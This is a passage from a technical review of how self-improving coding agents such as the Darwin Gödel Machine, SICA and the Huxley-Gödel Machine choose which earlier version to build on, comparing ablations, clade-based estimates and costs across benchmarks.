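The standard example is a simulated robot in a maze. The robot can't see the whole maze, so the search has to evolve a controller that turns sensor readings into movements. If the score is the robot's closeness to the goal, the search ends up keeping mostly robots that drive into a dead end beside the goal. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) describes these dead ends as local optima. A robot on the right route may first have to move away from the goal, and selection by closeness removes it before it can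 get there.

Novelty search rewards each controller for behaving differently from earlier ones, and uses the score only to detect when a robot has reached the goal. In the maze, a controller's behaviour is its robot's end point, and its novelty is the average distance from that point to the nearest end points of other current controllers and an archive of past ones. Once many robots have finished in the dead end, another that finishes there has low novelty, so the search spreads into parts of the maze that no robot has reached.

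*Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) later compared the methods on harder mazes, with 100 runs of each. In the "very hard" maze, novelty search found the goal in 85 runs, while the search guided by closeness to the goal never found it. In the "extremely hard" maze, novelty search succeeded in 48 runs and the closeness-guided search in none. Random search also failed every time in that maze, so random exploration alone doesn't explain novelty search's results.

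Novelty search suits a maze because the floor area is limited, so a search that keeps going to new places will eventually cover most of it. These runs also lasted more than 50,000 evaluations. A coding agent, however, can differ from its parent in endless useless ways, and its designers can test perhaps a hundred edits. Novelty search took parents from the current population and used its archive only to measure novelty. Designers of self-editing agents instead chose parents from the archive and considered their scores when doing so.

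### Parent choice in the Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine of Zhang and colleagues starts with an archive that holds one simple agent. The agent runs on a language model whose weights never change, and it has two tools, one for shell commands and one for viewing and overwriting whole files. Each iteration then works as follows:

1. The system draws a parent at random from the archive, by a rule that favours high scores and few children.
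2. A separate language model reads the log of a task that the parent failed, along with the task's hidden tests. It picks one general improvement and writes it up as a feature request.
3. The parent carries out the request on a copy of its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent in stages. On SWE-bench, every new agent gets 10 tasks, and those that can still edit code get 50 more. An agent that solves over 40% of these 60 and ranks among the archive's top two gets another 140.
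5. If the new agent compiles and can still edit a codebase, it enters the archive, whatever its score.

The condition for entry is therefore that the agent works, and a version that scores far below its parent can still get in. The score matters only in the first step, where each agent's chance of selection is proportional to

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

Here α is the share of tasks the agent solves and n is the number of its working children. The second factor, which Zhang and colleagues call a novelty bonus, measures how little the system has tried an agent, not how unusual the agent is. Every agent that scores below 100% keeps some chance of selection.

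In the running example, the score factor is 0.269 for A and 0.198 for B. A already has one working child, which halves its weight to 0.134. B has none, so its weight stays at 0.198. The system will therefore choose B as the next parent about 60% of the time, even though B scores lower. If it chooses A and gets C, the version with new instructions and the old tool, the parent after that will be B or C about 80% of the time. Both are one edit away from D, which scores 47%.

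The same formula can select a strong agent too rarely. Suppose the archive holds one agent at 50% with four working children and 20 agents at 30%, of which 16 have one child each and four have none. The best agent will be the parent of only about one in 15 new edits. Its share falls further as the archive fills with mediocre versions.

After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0%. On Polyglot, a benchmark of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark, and from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search.

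In the line that led to the best SWE-bench agent, the new agent scored below its parent twice, at iterations 4 and 56. A greedy system would have discarded both agents, but later edits on the same line produced an agent better than all its predecessors. Either drop could have been partly or wholly noise, since a typical edit in this system changes the result on about 13 of 58 tasks. It is also unknown whether a line without drops would have produced an equally good agent.

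### What the ablations compare

An ablation removes one part of a system to see how much the part contributes. Zhang and colleagues report three:

| Version | Who can be a parent | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | any agent in the archive | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Greedy | the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive | the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Fixed improver | any agent, but the initial agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |

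The main comparison includes a version without an archive, which always builds on its latest self. It accepts every edit that leaves the agent able to edit code, no matter how far the score falls, so it resembles a Metropolis search at infinite temperature. This is almost the opposite of the greedy rule, though the two are easy to confuse. The version without an archive finished three points above its starting score on SWE-bench and at its starting score on Polyglot.

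This result is good evidence against accepting every working change without being able to return to an earlier version. A bad edit weakens the agent that writes the next one. In this version, only 32.5% of new agents could still edit code, compared with 51.3% in the full system. But the result is not evidence against the greedy rule, which would have rejected the harmful edits.

In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues test a greedy version that uses only the best agent so far as a parent. On SWE-bench, the full system beat the version without an archive by 27 points. Returning to the best agent after a bad edit accounted for 16.7 of those points, and allowing other agents to be parents added the remaining 10.3. On Polyglot, the split was 16 and 8. So roughly two thirds of the archive's advantage came from being able to go back to the best agent, which doesn't require lower-scoring parents.

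The full system's eight-point lead over greedy search is the best direct evidence that keeping lower-scoring parents helps a self-modifying agent, but it isn't strong. Zhang and colleagues report repeated runs only for the full system on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The lead looks large next to that spread, but greedy search can get stuck at a poor local optimum in one run and escape it in another, so its scores could vary more.

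The budgets also differed. All versions ran for the same number of iterations, but on SWE-bench the full system cost about $22,000, while the version without an archive and the one with a fixed improver cost about $10,000 each. Better agents tend to cost more to run, and the staged tests give them more tasks. Zhang and colleagues reply that a method that keeps improving is worth more than a cheaper one that stalls. That is reasonable if the cheaper method has stalled. But they give no cost for the greedy version, so readers can't tell which rule gained more per dollar.

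The fixed-improver version had a wide choice of parents but didn't modify itself, and the greedy version modified itself without a wide choice of parents. Both ended near 39% on SWE-bench, and only the version that combined the two features reached 50%. This fits the idea that some low scorers are valuable because they write better edits, though four scores are too few to establish it.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, repeated the no-archive ablation with five runs per method. Their system extends the Darwin Gödel Machine so that an agent can also rewrite the part of itself that decides what to improve. That part is told how many iterations remain, so it could in principle take more risks early in a run. In the ablation, each new agent replaced its predecessor. The table gives median scores on held-out tasks after 100 iterations, with 95% confidence intervals:

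| Task | Initial agent | No archive | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting whether a conference accepted a paper | 0.0 | 0.0 (0.0 to 0.560) | 0.710 (0.590 to 0.750) |
| Designing rewards to train a robot | 0.060 | 0.116 (0.0 to 0.348) | 0.372 (0.355 to 0.436) |

Both differences between the full system and the ablation are statistically significant. The zeros in the first row exaggerate the gap, because the initial agent failed only by formatting its answers wrongly, which a single good edit could fix. The wide intervals without an archive suggest that some runs did find useful changes. These results make it much more certain that always building on the latest version is a bad policy, but they don't settle whether lower-scoring parents help, because none of the baselines always builds on the best agent.

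*SelfSearch* (2026) includes a smaller comparison of the same kind, in which self-editing agents made ten revisions each. One search always built on the latest version. The other alternated between exploring and exploiting, using a random parent from its archive on even-numbered revisions and the highest scorer on odd-numbered ones. With one language model, the version selected at the end was revision 8 in the latest-version search and revision 10 in the archive search. With another model, it was revision 6 and revision 9, respectively. The archive searches were apparently still finding better agents after the latest-version searches had peaked, but two runs of each are too few to rely on.

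### Weighing scores against the rest of the archive

*RSI-Opt* (Lu, Sun and Lin, 2026) uses an archive to improve agents that supervise the training of neural networks. The agent can change the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights, during training. A separate improver, whose instructions never change, rewrites the agent's policy, which consists of a prompt, written procedures, a code library and a schedule for making decisions. Every valid new policy enters the archive, including those that score below their parents.

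The chance that a policy becomes the next parent is proportional to

sigmoid(λ(s − m))/(1 + n), where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here, s is the policy's score, m is the median score in the archive, n is the number of children the policy has, and λ determines how much score differences matter. Lu and colleagues don't state the value of λ, so this example uses 1. A strong policy one point above the median with four children has a weight of 0.731/5, or 0.146. A weak policy one point below the median with no children has a weight of 0.269, so the system is 1.8 times as likely to pick the weak one. Once the weak policy has one child, its weight drops to 0.134, and the strong policy becomes slightly more likely to be picked.

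For any λ, the sigmoid stays below 1, so a policy with four children weighs less than 0.2, whatever its score. A policy at the median with no children weighs 0.5 for any λ, which is more than any policy that has children. The rule therefore selects nearly every policy in the upper half of the archive before it selects the leader again.

The Darwin Gödel Machine compares each agent's score with a fixed 50% rather than the median. Its score factor is 0.5 for an agent at 50% and 0.047 for one at 20%, so the better agent must have ten working children before an agent at 20% with none is more likely to be chosen as a parent. This still gives weak agents a good chance of becoming parents, but makes it much less likely that every agent will become one.

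Over five generations of four policies each, the best score in RSI-Opt's archive rose from 10.30 to 14.63 standard deviations above an ordinary training recipe. Lu and colleagues note that they did not isolate the archive's contribution to this gain. A weak parent is less risky in their system than in a self-modifying one, because a fixed improver, not the parent, writes every edit.

Their results suggest that old versions are also useful when later ones become too specialised. On the tasks that guided the search, the score rose at every checkpoint. On three machine-learning tasks not used in the search, it rose from 8.71 to 9.75 after the first generation, then fell, ending at 8.23, probably because the later policies had become too specialised. A system that kept only its best scorer would have lost the first-generation policies, but the archive still holds them, so a search with a broader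 set of tasks could build on them.

### Building only on the best version

Robeyns and colleagues call their system the Self-Improving Coding Agent, or SICA. Its best version so far always writes the next edit, and "best" refers to a utility that combines three measurements per problem:

U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − cost/$10) + 0.25 × (1 − time/300 seconds)

Cost and time count only up to those limits, and a problem on which the agent runs out of time earns half its utility.

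A strict rule of this kind depends heavily on what the utility includes. SICA's fourth edit raised its SWE-bench score from 22% to 38%, but it also raised the average cost per problem from $1.84 to $2.70 and the average time from 127 to 148 seconds. On these averages, with the four benchmarks weighted equally, the utility fell from about 0.60 to 0.57. The rule would therefore have made the third version the parent of the next, despite its lower SWE-bench score, and the fourth would have had no children. The next agent could still read the fourth version's record and copy its ideas, so less would be lost.

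The strict rule also protected the run from a bad edit. The thirteenth edit cut the SWE-bench score from 44% to 27%. By the same calculation, the fourteenth edit started from an earlier version, and it reached 53%. A system that always built on its latest version would have had to recover the lost score first.

SICA gained 36 points on SWE-bench for about $7,000, and the Darwin Gödel Machine gained 30 for about $22,000. Both relied mainly on the same version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of SICA's greedy search on cost, because SICA also began with a more elaborate agent, used a second model for reasoning and was tested on a different sample of tasks. But SICA's run does show that a system can improve a great deal without ever building on a version it ranks lower.

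### What exploration costs

Each iteration of the Darwin Gödel Machine costs about $275, whichever parent it uses. Whether an iteration spent on a weaker parent is wasted depends on what else it could have produced. *Organon* (Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) records such choices in unusual detail. Organon is an agent that searches for better programs and revises its own search rules as it works, with at most 100 attempts per task.

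In one programming-contest task, the agent noticed that its most popular ideas were running out and began to require structural changes to the leading program. One such change, 88 lines long, lost 8% of the score. Another, 72 lines long, lost 54%. The agent then sorted the run's edits by size:

| Size of edit | Improved on the parent | Average score relative to the parent |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 lines | 11 of 18 | 1.013 |
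| 20 to 140 lines | 24 of 61 | 1.06 |
| More than 140 lines | 1 of 11 | 0.68 |

The agent responded by limiting the size of changes to the leading program. The last 23 attempts set no new record, and it blamed its own demand for structural changes. That may be right, but the best score had already risen from 3.67 million to 8.88 million, so further gains were probably harder to find anyway.

The table also shows that success rate alone is a poor guide to exploration. Medium-sized edits failed more often than small ones but gained more on average. Very large edits caused the biggest losses because of the changes the agent attempted, not because it had chosen a weak parent.

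In another run, on planning a cleaning route, the agent spent six of eight attempts modifying the leading program, and all six made it worse. It then made recently used parents less likely to be picked, and the next batch of attempts set a new record after 20 attempts without one. Three of the final program's ancestors were worse than their own parents. In a database task, the agent realised that all the current leaders descended from the starting program's only child, but the search had dropped the starting program from its pool long before.

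Building on weaker programs did not always help. While speeding up a neural network's code, the agent reserved some attempts for building on older, more compact programs. It stopped doing this after none of 13 redesigns matched the best program in its batch.

The agent also became more cautious as its budget ran out. In the cleaning-route task, it stopped attempting deep redesigns once 14 or fewer attempts remained, because such risky changes need follow-up attempts to raise the score. In the neural-network task, it kept its last nine attempts for checks and refinements. This agrees with the horizon arithmetic, in which the acceptable loss shrinks as fewer edits remain. However, Ahmed and colleagues analysed only one run per task, so we can't tell what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently.

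Exploration would be easier if tests took less compute. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes a self-improving coding agent that replaces most benchmark runs with a language model that compares proposed changes in pairs. The system turns these comparisons into a ranking, then chooses parents from the whole archive based on that ranking, measured accuracy and how rarely it has visited each version. This saves the most testing on agents like B, which the system might otherwise test at length only to confirm that they score a little lower.

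### Comparisons at equal budgets

Several recent studies compare searches that keep an archive or population of programs with simpler searches given the same resources. In all of them, a fixed language model edits some other program, so a lower-scoring parent can be a better starting point, but it has no role in making the edits.

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares ShinkaEvolve, an evolutionary system with dozens of settings, with two very simple methods on nine mathematical problems. Each method had $20 to spend per problem. The first simple method asks a language model for many independent programs and keeps the best. It matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. The second asks for a batch of programs, then shows the model a random selection of those that ran and asks for another batch. It matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six.

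The second method doesn't use scores until the end. Any program that runs can be a parent, which is also the Darwin Gödel Machine's condition for entering its archive. The method worked well for Gideoni and colleagues, whereas building on the latest working agent failed badly for Zhang and colleagues. This is probably because a bad program in Gideoni and colleagues' experiment is only one of many parents and doesn't damage the model that writes the next batch.

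The researchers found that the definition of the problem mattered more than the search. On one problem, every method improved the best known bound only from 0.3523 to 0.3521, but after the researchers reformulated it, every method reached 0.3482. For a self-modifying agent, the equivalent of reformulating the problem would be widening the choice of possible edits.

Gideoni and colleagues also had the methods design scaffolds for agents that solve competition mathematics. Each method chose its winner after only three evaluations. When the researchers repeated the evaluations ten times, the scores fell, and ShinkaEvolve's scaffold had a 49% chance of beating the one from independent sampling. Both scaffolds did worse than asking the model several times and taking the most common answer. Tests this noisy give even a careful rule for choosing parents little reliable information.

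Evolution did better than independent prompting in *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026), which evolves programs that manage mobile networks. Each method had ten runs of up to 64 proposals. Independent prompting improved little after its first few proposals, while all three evolutionary variants kept improving to the end.

*Efficiency Matters in Autonomous Research* (Yang and Cao, 2026) compared greedy, beam, tree and evolutionary search on 12 tasks that involve making software faster. Each search had 500 evaluations and kept up to 64 candidates at a time. No method was the most efficient on every task. Beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the best candidates and extends them all, often improved fastest at first. Tree and evolutionary search often caught up with it or overtook it later. Greedy search worked well where small refinements were reliable.

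Evolutionary search did best on the tasks where edits often crashed the program, because it could continue from other candidates in its population. Self-modification is probably similar to those tasks, since nearly half of the new agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine's full system could no longer edit code. But the greedy search in this comparison ran 64 separate lines, whereas SICA runs only one. Each line got about eight evaluations on average, so the search had plenty of variety but little depth.

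The way a budget is split between separate runs and iterations per run can change which evolutionary strategy scores best. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) tested three strategies on five tasks, varying the number of runs and the iterations per run. On one task, the strategy that looked worst with a single run was the best with forty. On another, the best number of iterations per run was well below the usual number, and using the extra iterations for new runs would have worked better. A designer with money for 80 edits should therefore also consider several short greedy runs from the same starting agent, an option that Zhang and colleagues' ablations don't cover.

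Yang and Cao propose running many greedy lines at once instead of choosing one search structure in advance. Their method keeps moving evaluations to the lines making the most progress and occasionally gives the others a turn, so a low-scoring line can get more evaluations if it is improving. Across the 12 tasks, this was more efficient than any fixed method and came close to the result of picking the best method for each task with hindsight.

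## Estimating an agent's promise from its descendants

An archive gives lower-scoring versions a chance to have descendants, but the Darwin Gödel Machine and SICA still evaluate each possible parent by its own results. Zhang and colleagues justify this by noting that self-modification is a coding task, so an agent that codes better should also edit itself better. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that recursive improvement in the Darwin Gödel Machine depends on this link between coding and self-editing. The link fails in the running example, where B solves fewer tasks than A but writes working edits more often.

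Wang and colleagues call an agent's ability to produce good descendants its metaproductivity, and the gap between this ability and the agent's own score the metaproductivity-performance mismatch. Because of this mismatch, their Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses parents by the results of whole clades, each made up of an agent and its descendants. One edit from their experiments shows how an agent might become better at making improvements without scoring higher. The agent changed its own code to make several modifications in a row, each refining the last, whenever the system asked for one.

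### Global and clade metaproductivity

Let T be the current archive, a the agent that the system edits next, and π the rule that the search follows from then on. When the budget runs out, the search has grown a final tree T_B and returns the agent with the highest value of some measure, Score. U is an agent's true success rate. Wang and colleagues then define global metaproductivity (GMP) and clade-metaproductivity (CMP) as

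GMP(T, a) = E[U(agent in T_B with the highest Score)]

CMP(T, a) = E[U(agent in a's clade within T_B with the highest Score)]

GMP is the Q-value of editing a, and it counts the returned agent no matter which branch that agent comes from. CMP covers only a's clade, which is a and its descendants. If Score always identifies the best agent, CMP is the expected success rate of the best agent in the clade.

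The edit with the highest expected score is not always the one that gives the best final agent on average. Suppose that one edit remains and the archive holds one agent at 50% and another at 30%. Editing the stronger agent is certain to produce one at 52%. Editing the weaker agent has a 20% chance of producing one at 70% and otherwise produces another at 30%, for an expected score of 38%. But if that edit fails, the 50% agent is still in the archive, so the expected score of the best agent is 54%, compared with 52% from editing the stronger agent.

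| Agent to edit | CMP | GMP |
|---|---|---|
| The one at 50% | 52 | 52 |
| The one at 30% | 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 30 = 38 | 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 50 = 54 |

Under GMP, the system should edit the weaker agent, because it can still return the agent that scores 50% if the edit fails. CMP ignores this fallback, so it can undervalue risky edits to low-scoring parents. Wang and colleagues still build their method on CMP because they consider GMP too broad to estimate in practice. They also point out that a Gödel machine likewise considers only the current agent and its descendants.

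### What Theorem 1 assumes

Theorem 1 shows that a system with access to every agent's true CMP could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. The theorem assumes that only the final agent counts, trials are repeatable, proofs use none of the budget, and each edit uses one unit of it. It also assumes that the budget is known and finite, and that the machine knows the utility function completely and so needs no tests.

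In this setting, the machine holds two agents at a time, a parent and its newest child. It keeps one of them as the next parent, and that agent produces the next child. The proof is then short:

1. Every agent created after this choice descends from the agent that the machine kept.
2. When the budget runs out, the machine must return its current parent or its current child. Both belong to the clade of the agent it kept.
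3. The best choice within that clade is therefore the agent that the machine returns, so CMP equals the Q-value.
4. A system that always keeps the agent with the higher CMP, and keeps the parent if they tie, makes the Gödel machine's choice.

The theorem follows almost entirely from its restricted setting. When the machine can't return to agents it has passed over, CMP equals the Q-value, and anyone who knows the Q-values of the best policy can act optimally by definition. The theorem doesn't show how to estimate CMP or how much an error in the estimate would hurt performance. It also doesn't cover the Huxley-Gödel Machine itself. That system has an archive, so its Q-value is GMP, and it spends much of its effort on tests that the theorem leaves out.

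### Pooling results across a clade

Wang and colleagues estimate an agent's CMP by pooling every test that the agent and its descendants have taken:

estimated CMP = passes in the clade / (passes in the clade + failures in the clade)

Suppose agents F and G come from separate branches. F passes 12 of 20 tasks, and its descendants pass 30 of 60. G passes only 9 of 20, but its descendants pass 42 of 60.

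| Agent | Own results | Descendants | Whole clade |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 12 of 20 (60%) | 30 of 60 (50%) | 42 of 80 (52.5%) |
| G | 9 of 20 (45%) | 42 of 60 (70%) | 51 of 80 (63.8%) |

Individual scores favor F as a parent, but the clade estimate favors G. Pooling also provides more evidence for each decision, since the estimate for G uses 80 results instead of 20.

The system doesn't simply pick the highest estimate, because a promising clade with few tests might then never get another chance. It uses Thompson sampling, a standard method for choosing between options with uncertain payoffs. For each agent, the system draws a random number from the distribution

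Beta(τ(1 + passes), τ(1 + failures))

and edits the agent with the highest draw. The distribution centres on roughly the observed success rate and becomes narrower as results accumulate. If F and G were the only candidates and τ were 1, G would win about 93% of the draws.

The factor τ is the total budget divided by the remaining budget, so it starts at 1 and grows during the run. With half the budget left, G would win about 98% of the draws, and with a tenth left it would win almost all of them. The search therefore explores most at the start, when a surprising lineage still has time to develop.

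### Choosing between an edit and a test

The Huxley-Gödel Machine creates a new agent when N^0.6 is at least the number of agents in its tree, where N is the number of single-task tests run so far. Otherwise it runs one more test on an existing agent. The tree has about 24 agents after 200 tests, 55 after 800, and 220 after 8,000, so the average number of tests per agent rises from about 8 to about 36.

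The system uses Thompson sampling again to decide which agent to test, but with each agent's own results instead of its clade's. In the example above, F would win about 82% of these draws, so the search would mostly test F while mostly editing G. This is sensible because the search eventually has to return one agent, and an agent that produces good successors may not perform well itself.

The system makes its final choice by comparing a low percentile of each agent's distribution, which is a success rate the agent probably exceeds. At the first percentile, an agent that passed all three of its tests gets 32%, while one that passed 45 of 60 gets about 60%, so the system chooses the second agent despite its lower raw score.

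### Whether clades predict later success

To check the estimate, Wang and colleagues recorded the highest success rate among each agent's descendants in every method's finished search tree. They then correlated that figure with the measure each method used to choose parents. For SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine, this measure was the agent's benchmark score. In the weighted version of the correlation, predictions based on more tests counted more.

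| Method | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.285 | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.357 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 0.778 | 0.512 | 0.626 | 0.873 |

A clade estimate normally includes the best descendant, so using it to predict that descendant's result would be partly circular. To avoid this, Wang and colleagues left out the agent's own tests and the entire branch that contained its best descendant. If an agent had three children and the best descendant came from the first, they used only the second and third children's branches. The high correlations therefore suggest that agents with one very good branch tend to have other good branches too.

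These correlations are useful evidence that a parent's own score is a weak guide, but they are weaker evidence about which method is better. Each comes from a different tree, grown by a different rule. SICA only builds on its best version so far, so its parents may have similar scores, which tends to lower a correlation. The adjusted clade estimate also needs an agent with at least two branches, whereas an agent's own score can be used to predict the result of a single branch. The difference is also small on SWE-bench without weighting, where the clade estimate accounts for about 26% of the variation in the best descendants' results and SICA's scores account for about 20%.

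### Results on coding benchmarks

Wang and colleagues gave each method the same initial agent and up to 800 single-task tests:

| Benchmark | Initial agent | SICA | Darwin Gödel Machine | Huxley-Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | 40.0% | 50.0% | 53.3% | 56.7% |
| CPU-hours | – | did not finish | 1,231 | 517 |
| Polyglot | 20.3% | 25.4% | 27.1% | 30.5% |
| CPU-hours | – | 572 | 2,385 | 347 |

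On SWE-bench, the top two methods solved 34 and 32 tasks. A single edit typically changes the results of more than two tasks, so this difference is weak evidence that one search is better. SICA's result is also hard to interpret because, after 360 tests, its prompts repeatedly became too long for the language model.

The saving in computing time is much larger, but it doesn't all come from choosing better parents. The Huxley-Gödel Machine also decides separately when to test, and it runs edits and tests in parallel. The experiment changes all three things at once, so it can't show how much the clade estimate contributes. Measuring that would require a comparison with a version that has the same timing and parallel execution but chooses parents by their individual scores.

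In a larger run, the system used all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and 8,000 tests. The best agent solved 61.4%, compared with 53.2% for the initial agent, both running on GPT-5 mini. Since the search used those same tasks, a better check is the 207 tasks in SWE-bench Lite that don't appear in Verified. On these, the success rate rose from 34.8% to 40.1%. SWE-agent, a leading system designed by people, reached 39.6% with the same model, or about one task fewer.

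### Agents without descendants

A new agent's clade contains only itself, so the estimate is at first just its own score. This is a serious limitation for B, which needs descendants to show its value but must win a draw before it can have any.

Suppose that A and B have each taken all 100 tests in the running example. B belongs to A's clade, so A's estimate includes B's results and is 76 of 200, or 38%, while B's is 36 of 100. With τ at 1, the system would edit B about 38% of the time. If the edit produced D, which solves 47 tasks, B's estimate would rise to 83 of 200, or 41.5%, and A's to 123 of 300, or 41%. The clade estimate reflects B's value only once D exists, so it can't justify the first edit to B.

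Early scores can also be too high. When tests run in parallel, easy tasks usually finish first, so new agents look better than they are. Wang and colleagues saw many agents pass their first ten tasks before their scores fell, and little bias remained after 50 tests. But the average agent gets only about 15 tests in an 800-test run, so the score of a clade with many new agents may be too high.

*Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* uses the pairwise comparisons as evidence about a new agent before it takes any tests. The judge compares the new agent's code with that of up to ten strong agents in the archive, without seeing benchmark tasks or results. The system then fits a strength θ to each agent so that the chance of agent i beating agent j is θᵢ/(θᵢ + θⱼ). Until an agent has its own test results, the system uses its parent's accuracy. B could therefore have descendants before its four-point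 loss counted against it. Ten comparisons cost about $0.44, while a test on 50 tasks costs about $6.

In one run, the system chose a parent that scored below several other agents but had the highest strength at the time. Its child reached 42%, the best score in the run. In a search on Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a command line, the agent the judge rated highest solved 18 of 50 tasks and the highest scorer solved 19. Over three repeats of the full benchmark, the judge's choice averaged 36.7% and the highest scorer 28.1%, slightly below the initial agent's 29.2%. The judge had detected in the code that the highest scorer's main new feature was switched off by default.

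These results support using a judge to decide which low scores to reexamine, but they don't show that it can recognise which agents will produce better descendants. Across 50 agents, the judge's ranking correlated at 0.68 with the agents' own accuracy, but *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* doesn't report a correlation with their descendants' accuracy. The judge can be a stronger model than the one that does the tasks. On Polyglot, the search reached 35.1% with a strong judge, 31.6% with a weaker one and 29.8% with none.

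### Averages, maxima and rates of growth

CMP depends on the best agent in a clade, but the estimate averages the test results of all its agents. Suppose one clade has ten agents that each pass 45% of their tests, and another has nine agents that pass 30% and one that passes 70%. If every agent takes the same number of tests, the estimates are 45% and 34%, so the search would favour the first clade even though the second contains a much better agent.

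Wang and colleagues reduce this problem by testing high-scoring agents more often, which gives those agents' results more weight. If the agent at 70% takes 60 tests while the others still take ten each, the second clade's estimate rises to 69 of 150, or 46%, just ahead of the first. But each agent takes each task only once, so on a benchmark of 60 tasks an outstanding agent can't contribute more than 60 results. In a large clade, the results of many mediocre relatives can still outweigh those 60.

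An average also lags behind improvement. In the earlier arithmetic, B's line started four points behind and caught up after 8 edits. But if the other line is a separate branch and every version gets the same number of tests, the average after n edits is 36 + 0.75n for B's line and 40 + 0.5n for the other, so the averages don't meet until 16 edits. Concentrating tests on the best versions shortens this delay. The estimate is also the same whether 50 edits remain or only one, although the true CMP depends on how much time is left. The budget affects only how random the choice is.

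*Beyond the Node* (2026) applies clade estimates to a search for problem-solving heuristics and gives less weight to more distant descendants. It multiplies each descendant's results by λ^d, where d is the number of generations from the agent to that descendant and λ is at most 1. If λ is 0.8, a great-grandchild's result counts about half as much as the agent's own. This prevents one unusual late version from dominating the estimates of all its ancestors. It also makes slow-growing advantages harder to detect, as with the bacteria that overtook their rivals only after hundreds of generations.

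The estimate measures how well a clade performs, which depends partly on its starting score. An agent that scores 60% with descendants that all score 58% gets a higher estimate than one that scores 30% with descendants that climb to 50%, even though only the second lineage is improving. The first agent may still be the better choice when few edits remain, but its high estimate is weak evidence that it can improve itself.

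A direct test would give two improvers the same starting program and the same budget, then compare the successors they produce. In the running example, A and B would each edit a fresh copy of A, so B's lower starting score couldn't affect the result. *Hyperagents* measures something close to this. As *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) describes it, the part that writes edits stays fixed while it produces new agents, and the new agent that scores best on one set of tasks then takes a separate test.

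Few studies compare earlier and later improvement procedures from identical starting points with equal budgets. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examined 114 studies of self-improvement and found that only 4 of the 26 claiming a better improvement procedure made this comparison. Of the 90 studies that described their own systems as recursive self-improvement, 22% evaluated two or more reruns of the whole process. Most evidence in this field therefore concerns the agents that a search produces, with much less on whether those agents have become better at making improvements.

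### Better evidence for each edit

*Mendel Gödel Machine* keeps the Huxley-Gödel Machine's method of choosing parents but changes the information used to make each edit. Earlier systems show the improver one failed task. This system can instead show it two attempts by the same agent on different tasks, which helps distinguish a recurring weakness from a one-off failure. It can also show attempts by agents from two lineages on the same task, so that the agent that failed can learn from the other's success.

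The second method provides another way to use a version like B. If B solves a long-file task that A fails, the improver can study B's attempt and build a similar tool into A's descendants. This uses B's idea without giving B any descendants or accepting its lower score.

With an open model, 200 tests and 24 edits, the two systems produced these results:

| Tasks | Initial agent | Huxley-Gödel Machine | Mendel Gödel Machine |
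|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified subset | 68.3% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
| Polyglot subset | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro, after a search on Polyglot | 16.7% | 13.3% | 26.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, after a search on Polyglot | 41.7% | 43.3% | 55.0% |

Both systems choose parents in the same way, so the 15-point gap on Polyglot suggests that the quality of edits can matter more than the choice between parents. But the number of repeated searches was small, so differences in score may partly reflect chance. In one ablation, without comparisons between lineages, the new system scored 74.6% on Polyglot, slightly less than the Huxley-Gödel Machine, even though it still had an extra source of evidence.

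The transfer results also show how much a clade estimate depends on its benchmark. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's agent gained 27 points on Polyglot, but its scores on the other two benchmarks hardly changed. If every descendant improves at only one kind of task, pooling their results makes the estimate more precise for that kind of task but doesn't extend it to others.

### Replacing the evaluator

A fixed benchmark can also stop distinguishing between agents. In a post about their experiments, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues report that long searches with a fixed evaluation stalled because every strong candidate came to look about the same. Their paper, *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026), describes a search that improves its evaluators along with its agents. These evaluators are language-model agents that, for example, review code or decide whether to accept a scientific paper.

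The search runs in periods that Iacob and colleagues call epochs:

1. During an epoch, each evaluator stays fixed, and the search chooses parents by clade as before. It also produces rival evaluators.
2. At the end of the epoch, the system tests the current evaluator and its rivals on an anchor, a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as papers with real acceptance decisions.
3. A rival takes over only if a cautious estimate of its accuracy is higher than the current evaluator's.
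4. The system then erases every score that depended on the old evaluator and recalculates the clade estimates.

The last step matters because a clade estimate pools old and new results. Suppose a lenient reviewer accepted 160 of a clade's 200 papers, and a stricter one accepts 8 of the next 20. The pooled rate is still 76%. A newer clade with a 50% acceptance rate under the strict reviewer would look much worse, although the older clade's rate under that reviewer is only 40%. When Iacob and colleagues kept the old scores in a control run, new evaluators hardly changed the ranking of agents.

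When the system erases scores, it has to test some old agents again. To limit this, it allows replacements only after 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on tests, which keeps total repeated scoring below twice the test budget. If it allowed a replacement after every test, repeated scoring could grow with the square of the budget.

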